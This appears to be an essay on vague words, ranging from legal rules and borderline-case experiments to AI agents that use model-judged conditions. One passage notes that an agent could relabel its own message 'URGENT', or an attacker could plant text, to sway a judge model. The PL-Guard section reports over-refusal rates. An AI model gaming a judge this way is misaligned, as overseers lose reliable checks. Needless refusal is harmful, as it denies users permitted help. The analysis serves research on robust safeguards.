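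The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into the theory of law. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) examines at length his best-known example, a rule against vehicles in a park. Hart thought the rule had a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a penumbra of uncertain ones, such as bicycles. His critic Lon Fuller replied that words alone don't settle even the clear cases. He imagined townspeople who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out wouldn't make the park safer or quieter.

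Hart also held that legal rules must always allow exceptions that nobody listed. In *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), Schauer argues this is a mistake. If he is right, whoever writes a rule can choose whether to allow unlisted exceptions. For example, an agent's spending limit could hold whatever happens, while its rule about late messages could leave room for emergencies.

### Boundaries that move with the purpose

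In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000, later Delia Graff Fara) proposes that "expensive" means costing *significantly* more than some norm, and that what counts as significant depends on people's interests. In one of her examples, a cook spills a few grains while making coffee. The amounts before and after are "the same for present purposes", because replacing the grains would be more trouble than it's worth. If the cook were using the grains to tip a finely balanced scale, one grain could matter.

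Her account explains why the sorites argument is appealing. When a traveller compares 400 minutes with 401, the difference isn't worth attending to, so either both times are reasonable or neither is. There is still an exact boundary, but it lies between two times that nobody is comparing at that moment. Like Williamson's boundary, it is hidden, but it also moves. Stanley (2003) criticises the theory in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, and explains that on her account the word's content stays the same while the truth of a statement containing it changes over time.

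Graff applies the same idea to desires. The amount of coffee that would satisfy her may shift as her options change. What satisfies a traveller's wish for a reasonable flight could shift too. With only flights A and B on the list, six hours looks short next to fifteen. Once flight C appears, at three hours and £150, the traveller may find six hours too long. A cutoff the traveller approved before the search, or a probability estimated from last month's trip, could then be wrong for today's choice.

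### Costs before and after the act

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, such as "at most 55 miles an hour", from *standards*, such as "at a reasonable speed". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which compares their typical costs, separates the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or other adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

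| Task | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | higher cost | lower cost |
| Working out what it requires before acting | lower cost | higher cost |
| Applying it to what somebody did | lower cost | higher cost |

Writing an exact rule takes time once, while judgement takes time on every occasion, so the better choice depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a user needs 20 minutes to settle an exact rule for flights, and 2 minutes to judge the options for one trip. The rule starts saving time on the eleventh trip, so it isn't worth writing for one wedding but is for a company that books thousands of trips. The comparison should also include mistakes. If a rule picks the wrong flight on one trip in ten and each mistake loses £40, those mistakes cost £4 a trip on average.

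Language models reduce the effort of judging, which favours standards. They don't remove Kaplow's other concern, that people follow a law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. A user who tells an agent to book something "reasonable" can't look up what the model will decide.

### A speed limit without a number

Montana tried to regulate speed with a standard, "reasonable and prudent", from 1955 to 1974 and again from 1995, after a national limit ended, according to KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes what happened next.

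On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new sports car for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour. It was daylight, and the road was dry and almost empty, but it was narrow, with hills and curves. The officer gave Stanko a ticket because he considered the speed unsafe there. He identified nothing else wrong with the driving and didn't say what speed would have been reasonable. Two juries convicted Stanko.

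The statute required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" and listed factors to consider, including traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight and the view ahead. During the appeal, the court asked the state's Attorney General how fast someone could lawfully drive a new car on a clear, dry day in light traffic. He answered that "it depends", partly on the officer's discretion. About 190 officers enforced the law without numerical guidance.

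In *State v. Stanko*, the court struck down this part of the statute by four votes to three. It held that ordinary drivers couldn't know when they were breaking the law, and that the legislature had left a basic policy question to individual officers, judges and juries. It also objected that the statute gave the factors no weights or order of priority. A solver with soft constraints needs that same information before it can start. Regnier, dissenting, would first have considered whether the law reached any constitutionally protected conduct, and then how clearly it applied to the conduct at issue.

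Montana adopted numerical limits the following year and has amended them several times since. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (2023) sets the general daytime limit at 80 miles an hour on interstate highways outside large urban areas and 70 on other public highways. It still requires drivers within those limits to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" for the traffic, visibility, weather and road. An officer therefore needs no judgement to ticket someone doing 85 on an ordinary highway, and can still act against someone doing 65 in fog.

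The case only partly applies to requests to agents, because the court was concerned with criminal punishment. A traveller who leaves "reasonable" to an agent may be happy not to know in advance what will count as reasonable. But the worry about 190 officers applies whenever many judges, or many runs of one model, decide similar cases.

### When people choose a vague plan

Users might be vague because it suits the task or only because it saves effort. Yu and Thompson (2025), in *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, tested whether people choose vague wording where it helps. Forty participants played a scavenger hunt on a grid, supposedly with a partner, in which the pair had to collect two items. Shorter routes earned a bigger bonus. For each of 12 grids, participants sent their partner one of two plans:

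- The vague plan was "We each take one item, picking the item that's reasonably close".
- The exact plan was that the participant would take the item closest to them, and the partner would take the other.

The exact plan made it clear who would take what, but on some grids the partner had to take a long detour. Nearly everyone chose the exact plan on grids where it was clearly the best one. The next table compares other grids with those, using odds calculated from the study's regression.

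| Type of grid | Odds of choosing the vague plan, compared with grids where the exact plan was clearly best |
|---|---|
| The exact plan was less fair and longer for the pair | 14 times |
| The exact plan was fairer but longer for the pair | 10 times |
| Both plans led to the same division | 9 times |
| Each player was equally far from both items | 3.5 times |

Many people still chose the exact plan on grids where it was less fair but shorter for the pair. Yu and Thompson suggest that these people recognised the vague plan as ambiguous on those grids and accepted some unfairness to avoid confusion.

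In a second experiment, 199 people each played 10 grids and then recommended one plan to a future player. The odds of recommending the vague plan were about 12 times as high among people who had mostly seen the exact plan work badly as among those who had mostly seen the exact plan work well.

The participants had only two plans to choose from, so they couldn't write "you choose first", which would have been exact and efficient on many grids. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer a vague plan to a *bad* exact one. Users are often in this position before a search, when they can't tell which exact instruction would be bad. The imagined partner could also see the whole grid and knew what both players wanted, whereas an agent may see every flight but know little about the traveller.

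### A formal rule with a judged condition

A program can enforce a rule that contains a vague word if something else decides whether the word applies. For the request "don't bother them", the rule might be "send no message after 22:00 unless it is urgent", with the night ending at 07:00. The program sends message *m* only if

- time(*m*), on the recipient's clock, is between 07:00 and 22:00, or
- judge(*m*) = "urgent".

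The second line is a *judged condition*, meaning a condition inside a formal rule whose truth a person or a language model decides. Here is how the rule might treat four messages on the evening before an eight o'clock meeting:

| Time | Message | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | Invitation | none needed | sent |
| 21:50 | Second reminder | none needed | sent |
| 23:10 | The room has flooded and the meeting has moved across town | urgent | sent |
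| 23:30 | Request for lunch orders | not urgent | held until 07:00 |

The user didn't have to think of floods beforehand, which was the difficulty with writing out exceptions in full. The rule divides the work as follows:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| No message goes out at night without the verdict "urgent" | proof, for all possible messages |
| Daytime messages never wait for a verdict | proof |
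| The flood was urgent | judgement |
| The lunch orders could wait | judgement |
| Nobody received a message that bothered them | neither |

The proofs assume that every message passes through the program. The user wanted no message to go out at night unless it *is* urgent. That follows from the first claim only if whatever the judge labels "urgent" is urgent, and nothing in the program establishes this. The last claim fails for a different reason. The judge never saw the second reminder at 21:50, which may well have bothered someone.

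The same design works for flights. The agent checks them from the cheapest up and books the first one that the judge calls reasonable. If the judge rejects A and accepts B, a program can prove that the judge accepted no flight cheaper than B. Unlike a time limit, the judge can also take the saving into account.

A program can't check a verdict on "reasonable" on its own, but it can check whether several verdicts are consistent. If the judge accepts a seven-hour flight and rejects a six-hour one that is otherwise identical, at least one verdict is wrong. This check uses one of Fine's penumbral connections and doesn't require a cutoff for how long a reasonable flight can be.

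### Dividing a policy into small questions

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) presents a system that turns a written policy into a program in which some conditions require judgement. A small language model answers narrow questions, exact functions pick out parts of the text or count things, and Python code combines the results. One customer-support policy in the paper calls for escalation when a user has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. Applying this policy requires judgement about whether messages raise the same problem, followed by an exact count.

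SCOPE builds the program in a loop:

1. It starts with the whole policy as one question and a small set of examples that people have labelled.
2. A strong model traces each wrong answer to a badly worded question or to the code, and revises the program.
3. Other strong models write new examples on which the program and the policy are likely to disagree. A "teacher" model labels each one from the full policy, and the example stays only if that label matches the one its writer intended.
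4. After at most eight rounds, SCOPE keeps the version that scored best on the original examples.

Mazza and Levi tested it on four tasks. The table gives accuracy, except in the last row, where answers could earn partial credit.

| Task | Small model, whole policy at once | Same model with SCOPE | GPT-5.5, whole policy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a critic of coaching messages | 60% | 85% | 94% |
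| Deciding when to escalate | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| Checking an agent's research plan | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| Finding which dashboard tiles a user means | 38% | 78% | 82% |

Dividing the policy lets a weak model perform nearly as well as a much stronger one. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the same programs, it beat GPT-5.5 on the second and fourth tasks. Errors are still common, and Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the teacher interprets the policy.

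*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records a language model's judgements as probabilities instead of forcing a yes or no. The system checks whether a chatbot has answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. For each of 16 statements, such as "the response refuses", the language model scores the words "True" and "False" as possible answers. If the scores are *q*ᵀ and *q*ᶠ, the statement gets the probability *q*ᵀ / (*q*ᵀ + *q*ᶠ). ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities, then calculates the probability of each rule's conclusion. If the conclusion of a rule about harmful answers has a probability above 0.5, the system instructs the chatbot to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if the conclusion of a rule about needless refusals is above 0.5, the system instructs it to answer.

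They tested four set-ups on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

| Method | Harmful answers to unsafe requests | Needless refusals or limits on safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| One model judges the whole policy | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the single judge, PL-Guard let through 11 fewer harmful answers and obstructed 23 more safe requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Another language model did the scoring, so these figures also depend on its judgement.

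For example, when one user asked how to blow up a balloon, the chatbot refused. The judge gave 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is harmless". Multiplying them gives about 0.54, just over the threshold, so PL-Guard correctly told the chatbot to answer. Another user wanted someone else's official record. The judge gave only 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the response is harmful". The resulting risk was 0.006, so PL-Guard kept the answer, which the benchmark counts as unsafe. ProbLog applied the rules correctly, so if the answer was unsafe, the judge's scores were wrong. But the answer pointed the user to the proper government office, and Chatterji and colleagues say it was arguably safe.

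The 0.5 threshold is also a cutoff, but it applies to the judge's confidence instead of the journey time. They warn that the probabilities aren't calibrated, so statements that score 0.6 won't necessarily be true 60% of the time.

### How consistent are the judges?

Mazza and Levi ran the dashboard task five times with each of four models. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the samples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Two open models running SCOPE programs did so on 5–7%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of SCOPE, because the two open models ran with reasoning switched off, which by itself tends to make answers steadier. The task tests which tiles a user means, so it is only indirect evidence about "reasonable" or "urgent". Borderline cases of those words could well produce more changes, since neither answer is clearly right.

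A judge can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it labels every message "urgent". Running a model without randomness makes its answers consistent only when the input stays the same. Chatterji and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter whether a response counts as a refusal. An agent that writes its own messages could turn "please send lunch orders" into "URGENT: lunch orders needed tonight" and get a different verdict. An attacker could plant similar text, a weakness that signed numerical limits avoid.

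Errors also accumulate. If a plan depends on ten verdicts, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right could be as low as 50%. A flawless proof that relies on those verdicts doesn't raise that chance.

Defenders can answer that every specification rests on judgement somewhere. Someone chose 22:00 and 7 hours before knowing about the flood or the fares. This is true, but a model makes a new judgement for each message, and the user can't correct them all in advance. Defenders can also say that changing verdicts matter least in borderline cases. If the model's verdict on flight B varies, the user gets either B or C, and may be content with either. This argument works better for a single traveller than for a company whose employees expect equal treatment.

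An agent would be more consistent if it stored verdicts and reused them, as courts follow precedent. But if Graff is right, an old verdict may not suit a trip with a different purpose.

Montana's later law suggests a stronger remedy, which is to set a numerical limit on what the judge can allow. The messaging rule could add that nobody receives more than one message a night, urgent or not. A program can prove that this limit holds however badly the judge performs, so a faulty or manipulated model could wake each person at most once a night. However, a second real emergency on the same night would have to wait until morning.

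## How people and language models use vague words

A limit of one message a night applies however a model interprets "urgent", but the choice of message still depends on that interpretation. The other approaches depend on it too, because a language model usually turns the word into numbers, whether the agent proposes a cutoff, estimates one, sets a range or draws a curve. The result suits the user only if the model uses the word in roughly the same way as the user does.

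The approaches also lead to different predictions about how people judge borderline cases. If "reasonable" has a hidden cutoff, then "this flight is reasonable and not reasonable" is always false. The sentence is also false if the word has several acceptable readings, because it is false on each of them. If the word applies by degrees, the sentence can be up to half true under Zadeh's rules. Researchers have tested these predictions by asking people about borderline cases.

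### Tall and not tall

In *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students at a Canadian university a picture of five men in a police line-up. The students judged four statements about each man. The man who was 5 feet 11 inches tall was the clearest borderline case.

| Statement about the 5′11″ man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46% | 45% | 9% |
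| He is not tall | 25% | 67% | 8% |
| He is tall and not tall | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 54% | 42% | 4% |

Nearly half the students accepted an apparent contradiction, and they accepted it more often for this man than for the shorter and taller ones.

Believers in hidden cutoffs explain the first two rows by saying that people who don't know where the line is would rather withhold a word than misapply it, so some deny both that the man is tall and that he is not tall. But cautious students could have chosen "can't tell", and few did. Caution also doesn't explain why anyone would accept a contradiction.

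The theory that a sentence is true only if it holds on every acceptable reading fits the 16 students who rejected both "he is tall" and "he is not tall", since neither holds on every reading. It doesn't fit the third row. Alxatib and Pelletier revise the theory by giving "tall" a strong sense, tall on every reading, and a weak sense, tall on at least one. Listeners normally assume the strong sense because it is more informative. But no man can be both tall and not tall in the strong sense, so listeners use the weak one, and "he is tall and not tall" then means that he is a borderline case.

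The share of people who accept a statement is not its degree of truth, although the percentages look like degrees because acceptance of the contradiction rises to nearly half in the middle of the range. Some individual answers don't fit any degrees. Of the 16 students who rejected both "he is tall" and "he is not tall", 11 accepted "he is tall and not tall", but under the usual fuzzy rules for "and", a combined statement can't be truer than its parts.

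Students who could answer only "true", "false" or "can't tell" could not partly agree. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) used a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). He showed 149 American students seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle closer to the square in each successive pair. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", for all seven pairs.

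Average agreement peaked at 4.1 for the third pair, close to the midpoint, as a theory of degrees of truth would predict. But the students disagreed about which pair was borderline, so averaging their ratings lowered the peak. The students' highest individual ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half the students gave some pair a 6 or a 7. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as classical logic would require.

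A fuzzy logician could reply that people also use 7 to agree with a half-truth, but would need a scale that separates half agreement from full agreement. Someone who believes that vague words have hidden cutoffs, or that a statement is true only if it is true on every reading, could call the high ratings mistakes, but would have to explain why so many people make the same one about the middle pairs.

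If the boundary of "near" moves between the two halves of the sentence, as Graff's theory allows, people who agree with the sentence aren't accepting a real contradiction. Some students rated a shorter version, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once, and they agreed with it just as much. Ripley takes this to rule out theories on which "near" changes its meaning from one use to the next, as "you" does when a speaker turns to someone else. The result is still compatible with theories like Graff's, on which the meaning stays the same and only the boundary moves. He considers such a theory one of the two most plausible explanations, along with his own view that borderline contradictions are true.

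In *Vague judgment*, Égré also derives the pattern from his model by assuming that people can shift their personal standard, for instance when they judge whether someone is "clearly tall" rather than just "tall".

### A described case instead of a picture

People seem less willing to accept contradictions about a case they can't see. For *Vagueness, Logic and Use* (2011), Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach asked 350 Canadian students to imagine a woman, Susan, somewhere between women who are clearly rich and women who are clearly not. About half the students got the word "heavy" instead of "rich". Students could choose from six answers, and the table combines both groups' answers.

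| Answer | Susan is rich | Susan is rich and Susan is not rich | Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8% | 19% | 32% |
| False | 20% | 56% | 39% |
| Neither true nor false | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| Partly true and partly false | 22% | 9% | 10% |
| Both true and false | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| True or false, but I don't know which | 12% | 3% | 3% |

Only 19% of the students called the contradiction true, compared with 45% in the line-up study. The students had no picture and more answers to choose from, and either difference could explain the lower figure.

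The 56% who called it false are right under both theories, hidden cutoffs and truth on every reading. The last column is harder for both theories to explain, because they count "either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" as true, but more students called it false than true. Rosanna Keefe, who defends truth on every reading, suggests that people hear this as "either she is *definitely* rich or she is *definitely* not rich", which is false of a borderline case. Of the same students, 73% called "Susan is definitely rich" false, but only 20% called "Susan is rich" false. So people don't generally treat "rich" as meaning "definitely rich". They may still do so in either-or sentences, but the study didn't test this.

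The first column compares the theories most directly, and no theory gets a majority. Twelve percent chose "true or false, but I don't know which", the answer that best expresses a hidden cutoff. Epistemicists can fairly say that speakers needn't know the right theory of their own words, but then what speakers say doesn't support epistemicism.

Serchuk and colleagues also tested how persuasive people find the sorites argument. They asked 243 students to rank several ways of saying that one small step makes no difference, with about half ranking sentences about heaps and the rest ranking sentences about being rich. Across both groups, most found an "if" sentence, such as "if X grains are a heap, so are X − 1", more persuasive than a denial, such as "it is false that X grains are a heap and X − 1 are not". Degrees of truth can explain this, since the "if" sentence is always nearly true and the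 denial can be only half true. But 67% preferred the denial to an either-or sentence, such as "either X grains are not a heap or X − 1 grains are", which Zadeh's rules don't explain because they give both sentences the same degree of truth.

Whichever theory is right, a user who says that a seven-hour flight "is and isn't reasonable" is probably reporting a borderline case, and a program that passes the sentence to a solver as a contradiction will misread it. Answers also depend on how the question is phrased. In the line-up, 45% denied that the man was tall, but only 25% agreed that he was not tall. If a user answers no to "Is six hours reasonable?", the agent shouldn't assume that the user would call six hours unreasonable.

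### How far people differ

The students in the line-up study split almost evenly over whether the same man, in the same picture, was tall. Other experiments have asked people for their cutoffs. In 1999, Bonini and colleagues gave Italian students sentences to complete with a number, such as the least number of centimetres a man must measure to truly be called tall. Serchuk and colleagues repeated this in English. They noticed that students could give a safely high number, since a man of two metres is certainly tall, so they asked other students directly for the smallest height at which a man still counts as tall. The table gives the average cutoff for each word and, in brackets, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread.

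| Word | Sentence to complete (142 students) | Direct question (80 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Tall (man) | 182 cm (6) | 167 cm (19) |
| Old | 59 years (11) | 39 years (16) |
| Long (film) | 144 minutes (34) | 99 minutes (44) |

Even with the first wording, a student one standard deviation below the average would call somebody old at 48, and a student one standard deviation above it would do so only at 70. In one of the Italian studies, the average for "old" was 77.

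Rewording the question lowered the cutoff for "old" by 20 years, more than the typical difference between two students. When an agent asks users for a number, the answer may therefore depend more on the question than on the user. Some students left the direct question blank or wrote that it was absurd.

### What a model does with "slightly"

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured how a language model acts on vague words. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, controlled how a simulated organisation divided its staff's time among three tasks. It had to turn instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" into a percentage. Tabach varied only the intensity word, testing each of ten words 30 times with the model's randomness set to zero.

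| Words | Median share of time for innovation |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60–70% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The ten words produced only five different medians. The model separated weak words from strong ones, but it treated the four weakest alike and gave "moderately" a lower median than "slightly". Tabach suggests the model may have treated "moderately" as a request for restraint.

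In another 3,000 runs, the prompt also included the current share. The choice of word mattered most when that share was low. When it was 0% or 5%, strong words led to medians about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones did. When it was 50%, the difference was 5 points, and when it was 75%, all ten words led to 80%. It makes sense for the difference to shrink somewhat, since a share of 75% can't rise by 40 points.

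The model's behaviour at 89% is harder to defend. With the five weakest words, it always made a small increase. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it never changed anything, usually with the explanation that the shares must add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to no change in 29 of 30 runs, but "drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30, typically to about 91%. Few users would expect the choice between those two words to determine whether the model makes a change.

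The experiment has no human baseline, so it shows that the model's scale is coarse but not whether it is coarser than its users' scales. Tabach ranked the words without testing the ranking on people, who might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same. Tabach also didn't test an instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may be this model's response to any request for "more".

### Words for probability

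Mosteller and Youtz (1990) provided a human baseline for probability words by combining 20 studies of the numbers people attach to them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 11 of these expressions to 19 language models and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each.

The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, which is closer than people's total of 85 to the 100 one might expect.

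Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent from one run to the next, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and it increased the differences between models. It also introduced new errors. One model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because its explanation was about how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model agrees with itself:

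1. They drew a random number from 0 to 100 and asked the model for a word or phrase that describes that probability.
2. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number.
3. They recorded the difference between the two numbers.

For example, if a model turns 30 into "unlikely" and then turns "unlikely" into 20, the error is 10. A model that always answered 50 in the second step would have an average error of 25.

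| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses only a limited number of phrases, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for less than 2 points of the errors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the 19 models did worse than they would have by always answering 50. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family, so an agent's reliability with such words may depend on which version its operator pays for.

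These errors could matter for agents that keep notes. Suppose a user accepts a 30% risk of missing a connection and the agent writes "a missed connection should be unlikely". If the agent later reads "unlikely" as 20%, it will reject flights that the user would have accepted. An agent can avoid this by recording the 30% figure.

### "Few" and "many" in pictures

A model can also use a word by one standard and judge its use by another. In *VAQUUM* (2025), by Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 203 English speakers gave 20,300 ratings of how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described photographs of 2 to 100 objects. As the number of objects rose, they rated "many" and "a lot of" higher and "few" and "a few" lower.

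The researchers tested five small models from 2023 and 2024 that process both images and text. They measured how likely each model was to write a particular statement about a photograph. They also asked the four that were trained to follow instructions to pick the most accurate statement from a list. The table shows how closely two of the models followed people's ratings. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation, and a negative score means the model tended to go against people's ratings.

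| Model and test | few | many |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, writing | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, choosing | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Molmo, writing | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| Molmo, choosing | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Molmo's choices of "many" agreed to some extent with people's ratings, but its tendency to write the word did not. When the models had to score a statement from 0 to 100, those that gave numbers mostly chose one end of the scale or the other, leaving little room for borderline cases. Newer models may do much better, but Molmo's inconsistency suggests that it is worth testing both their judgements and their writing. If one model writes an agent's messages and also judges whether they are "urgent", testing only its judgements won't show how it uses the word when it writes.

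### The average speaker and this user

Most of these comparisons measure a model against the average person, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide meaningful differences between people. For the word "possible", the human average is 37, but Petridis and colleagues report that people split between numbers near 0 and numbers near 50. A model that answered 37 would match the average but very few individuals.

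The same thing can happen with flights. Suppose half of an agent's users accept journeys of up to 5 hours and the other half accept up to 9. The average cutoff is 7 hours, so an agent that uses it books flight B, which takes 6 hours, for everyone. The agent's cutoff matches average usage exactly, but half its users get a flight they consider too long.

Models may also understate how much people differ. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares the proportions that people and models associate with words such as "many". The middle half of people's answers for "many" spanned 30 percentage points, while for one group of models it spanned 20. An agent that asked a model for the range of acceptable readings could therefore get a range that is too narrow. If the agent accepts only what holds on every reading in that range, it can "prove" things that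 some users would deny.

Average usage can also be irrelevant to what a speaker means, because the speaker's intention generally determines what a word like "tall" is measured against. In an example from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a babysitter calls a five-year-old "quite tall", meaning tall for his age. A survey of how people use "tall" would not reveal that meaning.

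Sometimes the speaker's intention doesn't settle the matter either. In a 1902 definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce called a statement vague if the speaker's own habits of language leave it uncertain whether the statement allows some possible situation. If a user's habits leave it uncertain whether a request allows a six-hour flight, the user has no cutoff to measure. Average usage is still a sensible first guess for an agent that knows nothing about the user.

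### Measuring users' own cutoffs

Tabach plans to give the same ten words to people, which would supply the missing human baseline. Finding out whether an agent understands its own user takes a different experiment, which measures each person's limits and compares them with what the agent did for that person. For flights, it could work like this:

1. Each participant describes a trip they are planning and makes a series of choices between two flights with different prices and journey times. The choices show how long a journey the participant accepts, and for what saving, without anyone having to name a cutoff.
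2. A week later, the participant makes the same choices in a different order.
3. The participant asks an agent for "the cheapest reasonable flight". The agent knows the details of the trip but not the earlier choices.
4. Before seeing the agent's booking, the participant picks a flight from the same list.
5. The researchers compare this pick with the agent's booking, with the flight that the average participant's cutoff would select, and with the flight that another participant picks on this one's behalf.

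The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes borderline cases as producing both competing verdicts and ambivalent judgements. The second session is essential for telling these apart, because competing verdicts would appear as steady differences between participants, and ambivalence as participants reversing their own choices from one session to the next.

Suppose participants repeat 90% of their choices, the average cutoff selects the right flight for 70% of them, and the agent does so for 72%. The agent's choices would reflect hardly anything about individuals beyond ordinary usage, so asking the user would usually be worth the interruption. If participants repeated only 60% of their choices, a score of 72% would be much less of a failure, because many of them would have no steady limit for the agent to match.

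Repeating step 3 with an agent that has seen the choices from the first session would show how much a record of past behaviour helps. Repeating it for a different kind of trip, such as one for a job interview instead of a holiday, would show whether a cutoff stays the same.

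## Whether a formal version can be shown to match the request

An agent could know a user's limits perfectly and still write them down wrongly, for example by leaving the wait between two flights out of the journey time. A solver can't detect this error because it uses only the written conditions. Lahiri calls checking the translation from request to specification the central bottleneck in formalizing requests. Programmers can test code against a specification, but the specification itself can be checked only against the user's intent, which nobody else can inspect.

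### Sound and complete formalizations

A formalization can go wrong by allowing too much or too little. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call it *sound* if everything it allows is intended, and *complete* if it allows everything that is intended. A correct formalization is both. (Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.)

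Suppose a user would accept any journey of up to 7 hours and no longer one.

| Formalization | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 hours | yes | no, it rules out flight B |
| At most 7 hours | yes | yes |
| At most 10 hours | no, it allows a nine-hour journey | yes |

Even experts can miss such faults. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always meets both conditions, so in Dai and colleagues' terms the specification is unsound.

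An automated test found the fault. Such tests check that the specification allows a correct output, then change that output to a wrong one and check that the specification rejects it. They need examples with known answers. For "reasonable", the clear cases provide some, since the specification should allow a three-hour journey and reject a fifteen-hour one. But every cutoff from 5 to 10 hours passes both tests.

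The definitions by Dai and colleagues also assume that each request has an exact set of intended outcomes, known to the user. If the user has no settled view on whether six hours would satisfy the request, no such set exists, and a formalization can be sound and complete only for the clear cases.

### Comparing several translations

When there are no known answers, a program can compare translations with each other:

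1. One or more language models translate the same request several times.
2. For each pair of translations, a solver looks for a case that the first allows and the second rules out, and then for the reverse.
3. If neither search finds a case, the two translations are equivalent, however differently they are written.
4. If a search finds one, someone decides whether the request should allow it.

If one translation requires "under 6 hours" and another "at most 6 hours", the solver returns a six-hour journey, which only the second allows. The user can then judge whether that journey is acceptable without reading either formula.

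Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, applied the method to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Their system, VERIMED, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times, and flagged 12 requirements whose translations differed. For example, one requirement set a limit on air in the blood for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next set a different limit for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.

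VERIMED gave these cases to a language model, which rewrote each requirement until all five translations agreed. The user reviews only the final wording. The translations eventually agreed for all 12 requirements, but the rewriting did not always preserve the meaning. One requirement originally said that a pump delivers a drug "at the set rate or set volume". The new version says "at exactly the set rate" and omits volume.

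Hall and Eiers also translated the finished formulas into English and then back into logic. All 64 were equivalent to the originals, which shows that the translations were stable. However, a formula with a wrong limit of 6 hours would also pass this test. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures whether a formula is faithful to the intent.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the commercial checker that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's rules, also compare translations. If too few translations agree, the checker returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, along with the competing translations and scenarios on which they differ. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. That figure applies to checking answers against the formal rules, where the system very rarely labels an answer valid when it doesn't follow from them. It doesn't measure whether the formal rules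 express what the company wanted.

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to requirements about the order of events. Two language models, each run at two levels of randomness, write four formulas. The system finds sequences of events that some formulas allow and others don't, and a language model judges which of these the text is meant to allow. The models then revise their formulas, and the process repeats until the formulas are similar enough.

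Before testing this, Saha and colleagues checked four existing datasets and removed 48.43% of the entries. The largest group was 76 test examples that duplicated training examples. Another 60 had wording with both a strict and a loose reading, and 18 had formulas that were wrong, trivial or unsuited to their logic. One ambiguous instruction for a robot was "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there," which leaves unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 on its way to AP1.

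The next table shows how often the final formula matched the dataset's answer.

| Test set | NeuroSTAR | Same models, one translation each |
|---|---|---|
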